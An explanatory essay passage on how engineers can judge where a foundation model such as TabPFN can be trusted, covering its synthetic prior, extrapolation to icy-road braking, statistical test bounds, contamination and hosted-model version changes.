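TabPFN is a model for tabular data, and its training distribution is a computer program. The developers wrote a prior over ways that data could arise, mostly networks of causes and effects with random structure and noise. They generated about 130 million synthetic datasets from it, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026), and trained the network to predict hidden labels in each dataset from the rest of the table. Given a real table, the network approximates the Bayesian prediction under that prior in a single pass, without further training.

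A program can easily check some limits of the region. The first version of TabPFN was trained on synthetic tables with 1 to 100 features and 2 to 10 classes, as *Fast and Accurate Zero-Training Classification for Tabular Engineering Data* (2024) notes, and *TabPFN* (2022) gives a limit of 1,000 rows. It is harder to tell whether a real table resembles the synthetic ones in other ways. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) warns that performance depends on this resemblance, and cites theoretical work showing that the architecture alone does not guarantee convergence to the right answer on arbitrary tasks.

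The range of tables covered by TabPFN's pretraining is different from the range of inputs covered by the table it is given. Suppose the engineers give the regression version of TabPFN a table of 1,000 stops on dry and wet roads and ask about a stop on ice. The table may be similar to those in pretraining, but it contains no stops on ice, so the prediction depends on how TabPFN's prior extends curves beyond their data.

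Engineers with access to the prior's code can generate synthetic tables, keep those that closely match their stops between μ = 0.4 and 0.9, and check how the curves in those tables continue to μ = 0.1. If almost none of the curves rises as steeply as 1/μ, the model will probably underestimate the distance on ice. Close matches are rare, so this may take a very large number of draws, but it lets the engineers inspect the assumption behind a prediction outside the data, which they couldn't do with a secret dataset. They also need the braking formula, or some stops on ice, to judge whether that assumption is right.

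### Defining the region by testing

Engineers who cannot see the training data can instead test the finished model on its intended task. They choose the operating conditions, draw cases from them at random, and count the failures. If about 30,000 independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate under those conditions is at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. This calculation doesn't use the training data or the architecture, so it works equally well when both are secret.

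The certified limit applies to the average failure rate over the conditions sampled. Suppose 30 of the 30,000 tests were on ice and the model passed all of them. Those 30 tests alone allow a failure rate on ice of up to 9.5%. If the car moves to a region where a tenth of its stops are on ice, its overall failure rate could be nearly 1%, about 100 times the certified limit. The limit doesn't cover conditions that never occurred in the tests, and a condition that occurs once in 100,000 stops has a 74% chance of never appearing in 30,000 tests. The sample also has to come from trips that the car's own planner chose.

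With foundation models, there is also a risk that the test cases were in the training data. A model may do well on a public set of winter photographs because it trained on those photographs and their labels. Tools for detecting this overlap miss many paraphrased copies, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that a benchmark that is not in the training data now may be included in a later web crawl. The engineers can avoid the overlap by testing on new stops recorded after the model's training has ended.

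The result applies only to the version tested. A company that offers a model over the internet may replace it under the same name, and the new version can fail on roads where the old one succeeded, even if its average accuracy is higher. Fine-tuning on the extra data point that corrects a softened potential also changes the potential's other predictions, so earlier tests no longer support a bound on its errors.

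Engineers who run the model on their own computers can store a digital fingerprint of its weights and prevent the system from starting if the weights no longer match. With a hosted model, they depend on the provider to keep the version fixed or announce changes. The EU summary is of little help, because developers need to update it only every six months, or sooner if new training data materially change its content. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test of whether a model derives from a particular training run, which requires knowing the order of the training data. The test cannot show that a model is unchanged, because a fine-tuned copy also derives from that run.

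The engineers may be able to save part of the old result by comparing the two versions. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two lead the car to act differently, so

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(the two act differently).

The engineers can measure the last term on fresh camera images without any braking tests. If both versions lead to the same action on all 30,000 randomly sampled images, the new version's failure rate is at most 2 in 10,000, with 90% confidence. The confidence is 90% because each of the two limits behind this bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. The comparison requires the old version, or its saved answers to images that the provider has not used for training. An update that noticeably improves the model will probably change too many actions for the bound to be useful, in which case the engineers have to repeat the braking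 tests.
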